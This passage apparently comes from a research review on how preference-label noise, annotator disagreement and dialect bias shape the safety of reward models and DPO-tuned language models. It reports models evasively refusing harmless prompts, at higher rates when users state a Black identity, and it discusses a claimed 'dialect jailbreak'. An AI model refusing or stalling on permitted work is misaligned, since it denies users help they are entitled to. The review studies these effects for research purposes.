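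Newer reward models show no consistent penalty for AAL. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten of them reasoning problems in both AAL and mainstream English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight scored the two versions differently, but which version scored higher depended on the task. On average, mainstream English scored higher on algorithm problems and AAL scored higher on logic and planning, but all the average differences were small. The test didn't include unsafe requests, so it cannot show whether the safety errors persist.

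### Unfamiliar text, unnatural conversion or biased labels

Reward models may do worse on African American Language (AAL) because their training data contains little of it. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public preference datasets used to train their models. The average AAL score was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAL written by people.

The unfamiliarity starts before preference training. Yang found that nine base models, which had only been pretrained, all predicted AAL text less well than mainstream text. She also compared the changes that different texts would make to a model's parameters during training. The changes from the AAL and mainstream versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in mainstream English. Deleting 15% of the characters from a mainstream text had about the same effect as switching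 to AAL. What a model learns from preference labels on mainstream text may therefore carry over poorly to AAL, even if the labels are perfect.

Models also do worse on AAL when questions have fixed answers. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, converted exam questions into AAL and gave both versions to seven language models. GPT-4's accuracy on social science questions fell from 85.3% to 71.1%. Because the answers are fixed, disagreement over what counts as a good answer cannot explain the drop. Some of it may come from the conversion, since only 93.7% of the questions kept their meaning when the team converted them back.

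Unnatural conversion may have affected Mire and colleagues' results. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Zhou and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, describe the output of the grammar rules as often incoherent. If reward models give lower scores to clumsy text, that would explain why all 17 scored the converted answers lower but only six did so for AAL written by people. However, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that artificial AAL understates the effects of real dialect. Conversion can add errors that no speaker would make, but it can also miss features that models handle poorly, so it is unclear whether it overstates or understates the effects of dialect overall.

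The remaining explanation is that annotators misread AAL or penalise it. Research on toxicity labels gives this some support. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAL tweets offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so part of the problem came from the labelling. Davidson and colleagues found similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

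Annotators can largely agree on biased labels. If 90% of annotators mistake a friendly phrase in African American Language (AAL) for an insult, two annotators chosen at random will agree 82% of the time, and the reward gap that best fits their labels will be 2.20 in the wrong direction.

Toxicity annotators judged tweets written in African American Language (AAL), but preference annotators mostly compare answers in mainstream English, so they had few chances to teach reward models directly to penalise AAL. Bias could still enter through the prompts, or through the AI judges that now supply many labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated AAL texts as more toxic than mainstream ones, though the average gap was only 0.09 points. All 19 rated AAL texts as less professional in tone, by an average of 0.77 points.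 *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) suggests that asking a model to compare two texts, as preference labelling does, makes such bias worse.

Unfamiliarity with the text is the best supported of the three explanations, because models struggle with AAL even on tasks that involve no preference labels. The other two could also contribute. To separate the effects, researchers would need to train reward models on the same dialect pairs with different labels.

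### Refusals by dialect, identity and language

A reward model's errors matter to users only if they affect the language model. Audits of finished models often count refusals, but a lower count can mean two very different things. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each variety of English:

| Case | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Total refusals |
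|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Dialect, with less needless refusal | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Dialect, with less protection | 75 | 20 | 95 |

The total falls by the same amount in both dialect cases, but only the last one exposes users to more harm.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, White or Singaporean. Others wrote only the instruction in AAL or in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. One model, Qwen, never refused, which fits Al Hasan and Biswas's finding that Qwen models are generally permissive. The other, Gemma, refused 1,743 times, counting replies that dodged the task. Only 38 of these were explicit refusals, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt:

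| Prompt given to Gemma | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
| Instruction in AAL | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Instruction in Singlish | 16 |

Haq and Saldías describe the lower evasion counts for AAL and Singlish as a "dialect jailbreak". The AAL result doesn't support this, since AAL drew slightly more evasions than standard English with no stated identity. The counts differed much more between prompts that stated an identity and prompts that didn't. Some of that difference could come from wording, because the prompts that stated an identity also mentioned a job in sales. The openings were harmless, so most of the evasions were unhelpful rather than protective.

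Haq and Saldías also found that replies to dialect prompts were slightly more negative in tone, which they interpret as weaker safety filtering. But a blunter reply can also be more accurate. When users asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., those who said they were Black or Singaporean got a vague mention of "legal trouble", while those who wrote in dialect were told that he had been convicted and imprisoned.

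Refusals also vary between languages, which differ from one another far more than dialects do. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Swahili speakers got better service here, but they could be less protected if the model also failed to refuse harmful prompts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found the opposite pattern in one version of Mistral-7B, which refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

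Models can also favor mainstream English over a user's dialect without refusing a request. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gave six open models the first part of real tweets in African American Language (AAL) and asked them to choose between an AAL and a mainstream continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". In the main audit, most models usually chose mainstream English, but Gemma-3 chose AAL 63.4% of the time. This exception may not be robust, since the figure was only 42.9% on a separate test set. The general preference for mainstream English matches the direction of the reward models' steering, but the study didn't compare models before and after preference training, so pretraining alone could be responsible.

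### Agreement among small groups of annotators

Most dialects and smaller languages have few annotators, but their agreement is often high. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) had three native speakers per language label prompts for ten African languages, including Amharic, Wolof and isiZulu. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026) had two native speakers per dialect work on translations into Indian dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* had three speakers of African American Language (AAL) check its conversions, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) asked annotators for several judgements of AAL texts.

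| Source | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Azime and colleagues | Whether a prompt is safe | Kappa 0.985 |
| Azime and colleagues | Which of ten harm categories it belongs to | Kappa 0.977 |
| *INDIC DIALECT* | Quality of dialect translations | Kappa 0.89 |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Whether a converted tweet keeps its meaning | AC1 0.86 |
| *Data Caricatures* | How far a text resembles AAL | Kappa 0.357 |
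| *Data Caricatures* | Whether it is appropriate | Kappa 0.101 |
| *Data Caricatures* | Whether it reinforces a stereotype | Kappa 0.009 |

The last two figures come from very few texts, but they fit the earlier finding that people agree less when harm depends on how a reader interprets the words.

Azime and colleagues' agreement figures are close to perfect partly because of how they made the data. A language model wrote each prompt to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and annotators apparently labelled the English versions before translation. When a language team's agreement was low, the researchers asked it to review its labels, without saying which ones were in dispute. The figures therefore show that people can agree on clear cases after review, but not how often speakers of these languages would disagree about borderline requests, let alone how often speakers of an English dialect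 would disagree about which of two answers is better.

Models can handle clear cases badly even when annotators agree on them. Azime and colleagues had an AI judge score how safely models responded to these prompts, from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0 in English but 32.2 in the African languages, while the much stronger GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 and 96.7. Weaker models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. Counting those replies as refusals would make a model look safer than it is, and the model could start helping with such requests as its command of the language improved.

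No study appears to have measured how often annotators agree on preference pairs in a dialect and then traced the effect of that agreement on a trained model. Each of the closest studies omits at least one of these steps. For *DiaLLM* (2026), two native speakers of each English variety chose between replies, but they judged which sounded more dialectal, not which was better or safer. The speakers in *DialectLLM* did judge which reply suited an assistant, but they were checking a method for generating dialect conversations. Mire and colleagues tested reward models that were already trained and kept the original labels, assuming that speakers of African American Language (AAL) would prefer the same answers.

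## What happens when the labels are changed

Comparing harm categories, target groups or dialects cannot show that annotator disagreement causes weaker protection, because they also differ in many other ways. Experiments that change the labels come closer, since researchers can keep the model and the prompts the same.

### Flipping labels at random

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reversed a random share of labels. They began with a single artificial pair whose better answer was known. A reward model trained in the standard way gave that answer a probability of about 80% when 20% of the pair's labels were flipped, and about 60% when 40% were flipped. The flip-rate formula predicts both figures, which correspond to reward gaps of 1.39 and 0.41.

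They then flipped labels in two real datasets, the helpfulness conversations from Anthropic's early data and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They tuned two small models with DPO and had GPT-5 compare each tuned model's answers with those of the same model before DPO. The table shows how often the tuned model won:

| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
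| Llama-3.2-3B, conversations | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, conversations | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

A model that learned nothing from DPO would win about 50% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, the tuned models kept between 64% and 86% of their lead over that baseline, and with 40% flipped they kept between 19% and 56%. Flipping a fraction f of the labels scales the first training step by 1 − 2f. If their lead shrank by the same factor, the models would keep 60% and 20% of it. Three of the four rows are fairly close to these values, although the theory doesn't imply that win rates shrink in proportion to this factor.

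The data in the left-hand column already contained annotator mistakes. If the original flip rate was 25%, one estimate for Anthropic's data, the added flips raised the total to 35% and 45%. DPO still improved the conversations even with the most flips added, so ordinary training can tolerate a lot of random error when the data contain enough similar pairs.

Reward models were less reliable in one case, where Wang and colleagues had a model write 20 answers, picked the one the reward model scored highest, and compared it with the model's default answer. For Qwen on the conversations, the picked answer won 63.4% of the time with no added label flips. With 40% of the labels flipped, it won only 43.9% of the time, so using the reward model made the answers worse.

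These results establish that flipped labels damage what a model learns, but they concern the quality of answers rather than their safety. The experiments also applied the flips uniformly across all pairs. Uneven safety coverage would require more flips in some harm categories than in others, and an average over a whole dataset can't show how large that effect is.

### When noise harms safety but not the task

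*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* measures safety separately, though mainly in simulated robots. The study used artificial users who wanted a robot to move at different speeds or in different directions, but who all objected to the same unsafe behaviour, such as entering a forbidden area or breaking a speed limit. The robot learned a range of acceptable movements from the users' choices, then combined them to perform a new task whose reward did not include safety.

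When the researchers flipped more of the users' labels, the robot broke the safety rules more often but performed the task about as well. They suggest that the robot still learned a varied enough set of movements to do the task.

The design also made this result likely. The robot learned about safety only from the labels, while its task reward came from a separate source that flipping the labels did not affect. A robot that had to learn both the task and safety from the same labels might have become worse at both.

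The result may still be relevant to chatbots. Label errors could weaken a model's safety without lowering its mathematics scores, because the model can learn mathematics from automatically checked answers. A developer who watched only those scores would miss the damage. The robot study illustrates this possibility but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

Two further tests in the same study help distinguish label noise from other problems. Giving the robot fewer comparisons mainly hurt safety, as flipping labels did. Training the movements for fewer steps slightly hurt task performance and left safety fairly stable. A loss of safety alone could therefore come from unreliable labels or from too few of them, and a developer could not tell which from that pattern.

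The researchers also kept the number of comparisons fixed but grouped them into smaller sets from each user, and safety got worse. They explain that when a small set contains two unsafe movements, the robot may learn to prefer the less unsafe one without learning that both are unacceptable. Text preference pairs have the same weakness whenever both answers are harmful, and even perfect agreement between annotators would not remove it.

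A small language test in the study had models choose between safe and harmful answers to a single question. The model trained with the new method chose no harmful answers, while a model trained only on the task reward chose them often. The test did not vary the flip rate, so the evidence that noise harms safety in particular comes only from the robot tests.

### Selecting pairs by agreement

Developers could avoid unreliable labels by training only on pairs that annotators agree about. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this idea on summaries of Reddit posts. In one pair, 22 annotators all chose the same summary, while another pair split annotators 11 to 11.

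The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other pairs. The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst.

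The researchers then compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
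| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The set with a range of agreement did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge. The high-agreement set did best on whether a summary matched the facts in its source, slightly ahead of the random set and far ahead of the set with a range of agreement. If some harms are easy to recognise and others depend on context, a developer who kept only agreed pairs might improve protection against the easily recognised harms but lose useful information about those that depend on context.

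The differences between the better sets may be partly chance. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement as the set chosen to cover a range of agreement, yet the two sets' correlations for factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. If similar training sets can produce such different results, the advantage of a range over high agreement alone is less certain than the failure of the low-agreement set.

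When the researchers used the reward models to tune a small summariser, the reward model trained on a range of agreement levels again gave the best results, and the one trained on the lowest agreement gave the worst. They measured quality by how many words and phrases each summary shared with a reference summary, which is a crude test even for summarisation, and they did not measure safety.

Selecting pairs by annotator agreement affects how difficult the comparisons are as well as how reliable the labels are. Annotators often agree because one summary is obviously better, so a high-agreement set contains easier comparisons. The low-agreement set may have failed because its labels were unreliable or because its summaries were too alike for the model to learn much from them. To isolate the effect of the labels, an experiment has to keep the same pairs and change only which answer counts as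 chosen.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

Ali, Zhao and colleagues come closer to a safety test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. A model without safeguards wrote the answers, sometimes after being instructed to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (recognising the user's feelings).

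The team turned these ratings into preference pairs by treating the better-rated answer as chosen. They then used DPO to tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions without safeguards, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. Toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1.

In one experiment, researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different rater groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 within both groups, so the difference probably came from what women and men objected to, not from how much the raters in each group agreed. A developer could therefore get different models from groups with equal agreement.

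Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores too, and its scoring may be closer to the standards of the groups whose models scored higher. The differences therefore show that the ratings changed the models, but not that one group is better at recognising emotional awareness.

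A separate experiment pooled all the participants and compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table gives the average change in toxicity from the untuned models:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

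Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among annotators contains useful information about safety and that developers should preserve it.

Keeping every rating also gives about three ratings per answer instead of one. The extra data probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping them all. The poor result for unanimous items may reflect a shortage of data more than any harm from agreement. Participants' ratings varied on about 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity would have left only around 260 of the 1,761.

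Majority voting was also unusually weak in this experiment. With five possible ratings and about three people per answer, there was often no majority. Two people who disagree always tie, as do three who all give different ratings. The team broke ties at random, so many "majority" ratings were one person's opinion, which would explain why majority voting did little better than using a single person's rating. Three annotators choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so the 53% figure may not carry over to ordinary preference pairs.

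Reducing the five-point scale to "agree" or "disagree" also cut the improvement in toxicity, from 0.242 to 0.198. Because this version dropped neutral ratings, it lost data as well as detail.

To validate the toxicity scores, the team compared GPT-4o-mini with two human experts on only 50 answers and found 85% agreement. Because every prompt concerned gender, the experiment cannot show whether preserving disagreement would help more in some harm categories than in others.

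### Reversing votes for unsafe answers

Annotators can also be consistent and wrong about safety. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example in data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one.

The researchers built a tool that finds recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, such as one using emojis or refusing the request. It represents each pair with about four of 32 such features, then estimates each feature's effect on the vote after accounting for length. A refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect the tool found in the Arena data. Avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14 points, and this penalty remained when the researchers removed pairs containing an explicit refusal, so voters weren't only penalizing explicit refusals.

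Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one chatbot had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, while the other often gave an unsafe answer, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B.

On the safety part of RewardBench 2, accuracy rose 37 percentage points, from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% after 1,000 were reversed. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

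This is the most direct evidence that labels on harmful requests can change how a language reward model scores safety. Reversing a fairly small number of labels had a large effect, although the repaired model still got more than half of the safety items wrong. The researchers did not use the repaired model to tune a chatbot, so the effect on actual conversations is unknown.

The voters in the Arena case mostly agreed, so the case doesn't support the idea that disagreement weakens protection. Collecting more votes from the same people would make the model more confident in the wrong answer, and a filter that removed contested pairs would keep most of these pairs. Only a judgement from outside the vote can identify the problem. The researchers decided that the voters were wrong, which is easy to defend for an illegal request but less so for consensual sexual content.

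Combining datasets can make consistent preferences look like disagreement. In Anthropic's early data, answering a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points, the opposite of the Arena result. A developer who trained on both datasets would give the reward model conflicting labels on similar requests, even if the annotators within each dataset had agreed perfectly.

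### A test of the whole claim

None of these experiments changed agreement in one harm category while leaving the others alone. A test of whether low agreement leaves a category less well protected could work as follows:

1. Collect at least ten labels per preference pair in each harm category, have some annotators repeat pairs, and calculate agreement separately for each category.
2. Select pairs for which nearly everyone chose the safer answer, so that the recorded labels start with few errors. Use the same number from each category.
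3. Choose a starting model and a set of test prompts for which the model is about equally safe in every category.
4. Train copies of the model after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 45% of the labels in one category. Leave the other categories unchanged, and then repeat the experiment with a different category.
5. Test each copy on harmful prompts it has not seen, and on harmless prompts about the same topics to check whether it simply refuses everything.

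The measurements of agreement would show which flip rates are realistic. The flipping would show whether those rates are high enough to matter.

The answer should depend on β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that the starting model gives the safer of two answers 20% of the time and that every annotator prefers it. At the optimum of the training objective, the tuned model would give the safer answer this often:

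| Flip rate | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 27% | 94% |
| 45% | 23% | 65% |

With a typical β of 0.1, the theory predicts almost no loss of safety until the flip rate is close to one half. Real training could show a loss at a lower flip rate, because labels are limited and developers stop training before reaching the optimum. The test should therefore include more than one β and more than one amount of data, since an experiment at a single setting could easily miss an effect that appears at others.

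### How many prompts and categories it would take

Suppose the copy trained on clean labels gives safe answers to 90% of test prompts in a category and the copy trained on flipped labels gives safe answers to 80%. With 300 prompts for each copy, the difference is 10 percentage points, plus or minus 6. With 50 prompts each, it is 10 plus or minus 14, which is compatible with no effect. About 200 prompts each would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with the same chance would take nearly 700 per copy.

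Those margins cover only the choice of prompts. Results also vary with chance in training and with which labels are randomly flipped. If safe rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, a comparison of two single runs has a margin of 11 points from this variation alone. Five runs at each flip rate would reduce it to 5 points.

A cheaper study could skip flipping labels and test whether the model ends up less safe in categories with lower agreement after ordinary training. The main limit would be the number of categories. With 14 categories, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. With the 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF, the threshold would fall to about 0.46. Adding prompts would measure each category more precisely but would not lower the threshold.

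Measurement error makes a correlation harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between agreement and safety is 0.7, but the measurements have a reliability of 0.6 for agreement and 0.8 for safety. The expected correlation in the data falls to 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.49, which is below the significance threshold for 14 categories. Finding no significant correlation would therefore be weak evidence against the claim. Other differences between the categories could also produce a significant correlation, so finding one would be weak evidence for the claim.

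### What else could produce the same pattern

A shortage of preference pairs can do the same kind of damage as flips, as the robot study showed. Using equal numbers of pairs removes this problem. At a flip rate of 20%, theory suggests that 1,000 labels are worth about as much as 360 clean ones. To test whether flips do anything worse than waste data, researchers could train one copy on 1,000 pairs with flips and another on 360 pairs without them. If both were equally safe, developers could make up for unreliable labels by collecting more of them.

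The severity of a harm could affect both annotator agreement and model safety. People may agree more readily that bomb instructions are dangerous than that an answer is condescending, and developers may also have worked harder to prevent bomb instructions. The model would then be safer on severe harms than on minor ones even if agreement had no influence. Flipping labels within one category avoids this problem because the severity of its prompts stays the same.

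The starting model matters because its earlier training may already protect against some harms. If the model refuses 98% of requests in one category and 40% in another, it has little room to improve in the first. It may also represent some harms more distinctly, and so learn them faster from the same number of equally reliable labels. Ali and colleagues reduced the influence of earlier safety training by using models without safeguards, but this doesn't make all harms equally easy to learn. Repeating the test with several starting models would show how much the result depends on which one is used.

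Transfer between categories could hide a real effect, because clean labels about fraud may teach a model to refuse requests about privacy even if the privacy labels are unreliable. Ali and colleagues' results suggest that such transfer can be large. Training on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity by about 0.15, or 60% of the reduction from training on toxicity. In the MiJaBench experiment, a model became much safer on prompts about a group that its preference data left out. The test should therefore include a copy of the model trained with no pairs from the chosen category, to show how much protection comes from the other categories, and a copy trained on that category alone.

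Random flips also differ from real disagreement because they are spread evenly over a category, so a model can average them out across similar pairs. Annotators who see nothing wrong with pity would consistently dissent on pitying answers, and the model could learn that pattern as easily as any other. Suppose 30% of the labels in a disability category favour the less safe answer. If they are scattered at random, the safer answer still has most of the labels on every subject. If they all concern pity and make up most of the labels on that subject, the model would learn to prefer pitying answers while its average for the category looked acceptable. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the model with the same share of dissenting labels, scattered at random for one and placed where real annotators dissented for the other, and reporting the results for pity separately.

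## Training methods and labelling practices that address disagreement

Methods for handling disagreement depend on what their designers assume causes it. If they assume every split vote is a mistake, training will override a minority that sees a real harm, but careless clicks will stay in the data if they assume every split is sincere. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on overall answer quality, and hardly ever on safety by harm category or group.

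### Correcting for random flips

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same chance, f, of pointing the wrong way. Label smoothing, called conservative DPO when applied to DPO, trains on both orders of each pair:

smoothed loss = (1 − f) × loss(recorded order) + f × loss(reversed order)

Smoothing keeps the model from becoming too confident in any single label. When a pair has only one label, the best-fitting gap is infinite under standard DPO but 1.39 under smoothing with f = 0.2. Smoothing doesn't undo the label flips, which have already pulled the vote share towards one half, and it pulls the share further in the same direction.

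Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

robust loss = [(1 − f) × loss(recorded order) − f × loss(reversed order)] / (1 − 2f)

This works because the loss on the reversed order cancels on average. If L is the loss on the true order and R is the loss on the reversed order, a correct label contributes (1 − f)L − fR and a flipped one contributes (1 − f)R − fL. When a fraction f of the labels are flipped, the average is (1 − 2f)L. Dividing by 1 − 2f gives L, the loss on a clean label.

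The next table gives the best-fitting reward gap when 90% of people truly prefer the safer answer, labels are plentiful and the developer knows the flip rate:

| Flip rate | Standard loss | Label smoothing | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.06 | 2.20 |

At a flip rate of 40%, the correction requires the 25-fold increase in labels described earlier. The divisor is 0.2, which multiplies random variation in the loss by 5 and its variance by 25. Leaving out the divisor wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the divisor only rescales the whole loss and doesn't change which model fits best.

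Robust DPO also gives every pair more weight in the gradient. In standard DPO, a pair's weight starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the model learns the pair. Robust DPO adds f/(1 − 2f) to that weight, where f is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40% this adds 2, so the weight never falls below 2, whether the label is right or wrong. The model learns the correct preference only because correct labels outnumber wrong ones across similar pairs. If a model could memorise each pair separately, training would keep widening the gap between the two responses, so the method probably needs short training.

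Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on continuing film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of 10,000 labels and trained a version of GPT-2 for about 1.6 passes through the data. A sentiment classifier scored the results, with 1 as the best score. They also applied the same corrections to a reward model, then trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
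|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing made DPO slightly worse but helped when a separate reward model was used, perhaps because reinforcement learning exploits an overconfident reward model. The true rate of flipped preference labels in Anthropic's dialogue data is unknown, so the tests on that data used an assumed rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for standard DPO and 39.2% for DPO with label smoothing. None of these tests measured safety.

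A single flip rate for the whole dataset also corrects uneven safety coverage poorly. In the earlier example of two harms with flip rates of 5% and 30%, standard training gave gaps of 1.82 and 0.66 instead of 2.20. If the developer corrects both with the average rate of 17.5%, the second gap rises only to 1.08, while the first grows without limit because its corrected vote share is 105%. To restore both gaps to 2.20, the developer needs to know the flip rate for each harm, which is a good reason to have annotators repeat some pairs in every category.

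### Estimating which labels to trust

Newer methods allow label reliability to vary from pair to pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped, using the length of the answers, how predictable their text is to the model, and the gap between the rewards the model currently gives them. A pair with an estimated probability of 50% has no influence on training, and above 50% the method trains the model towards the answer labelled as worse.

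The loss also gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability. If the estimated flip probability is 20% and the model gives the recorded choice a 10% chance, standard DPO would weight the update by 0.9, while this method weights it by 0.21. This is sensible if the annotator made a mistake, but it also discounts correct labels that could teach the model about harms it does not yet recognise.

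*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means the label is fully trusted, 0.5 means it is ignored, and 0 means it is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. When the researchers flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, the tuned model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew, and it was higher than that of standard DPO trained on the unflipped labels.

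The method outperformed training on the unflipped labels, so it changed the influence of labels the researchers had left alone. Win rates don't show whether it corrected real mistakes in the original data or overrode dissenting annotators in favour of what the model had learned from the rest.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels when each pair has only one label. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, then even with the true vote share known, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong as often as people choose the less popular answer. That is 10% of the time on a pair that splits 90/10 and 40% on one that splits 60/40. Automatic correction is therefore least dependable on contested pairs.

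### Reliability weighting, step by step

Several labels per pair give a method more to work with. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), by Huang, Zong and colleagues, uses them to estimate how reliable each annotator is:

1. Begin with a guess at the true label of each pair: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each label when each of the three is true.
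3. Use those estimates to revise the guesses about the true labels, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.
4. Score each annotator's reliability as their average accuracy across the three true labels.
5. Drop the pairs that the method now considers ties.
6. For each remaining pair, add up the reliability scores on each side, ignoring votes for a tie, and convert them to shares P and 1 − P.
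7. Turn the shares into a weight and multiply the pair's DPO loss by it.

The weight depends on entropy, H, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split:

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ × [1 + tanh(1 − H)]

The tanh function compresses larger values, and tanh 1 is 0.76. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, P is 0.6 and H is 0.97. The weight is then ½ × (1 + tanh 0.03), or about 0.51.

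| Vote among five equally reliable annotators | Weight |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.51 |

With these settings, a pair on which annotators split three to two still has 58% of the influence of a unanimous pair, although Huang and colleagues describe contested pairs as getting minimal weight. Dropping ties matters more than this weighting, because the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, leaving about a fifth fewer pairs for training.

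The ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, is consistent with this. The next table shows win rates on two sets of user requests for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without pairs the annotators were unsure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
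| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Without weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels, and the weights added about one point. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method did slightly worse than standard DPO on Arena-Hard (77.1% against 78.2%). HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the team used each label's position in the list as a stand-in, which may treat labels from several people as one annotator's. The training labels were for helpfulness only, and the benchmarks did not test safety.

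### The cost to contested harms

The method assumes that every pair has one true preference. An annotator who consistently objects to pitying answers about disability, when most annotators do not, will look inaccurate. Their reliability score then falls, and their votes count for less on other pairs too.

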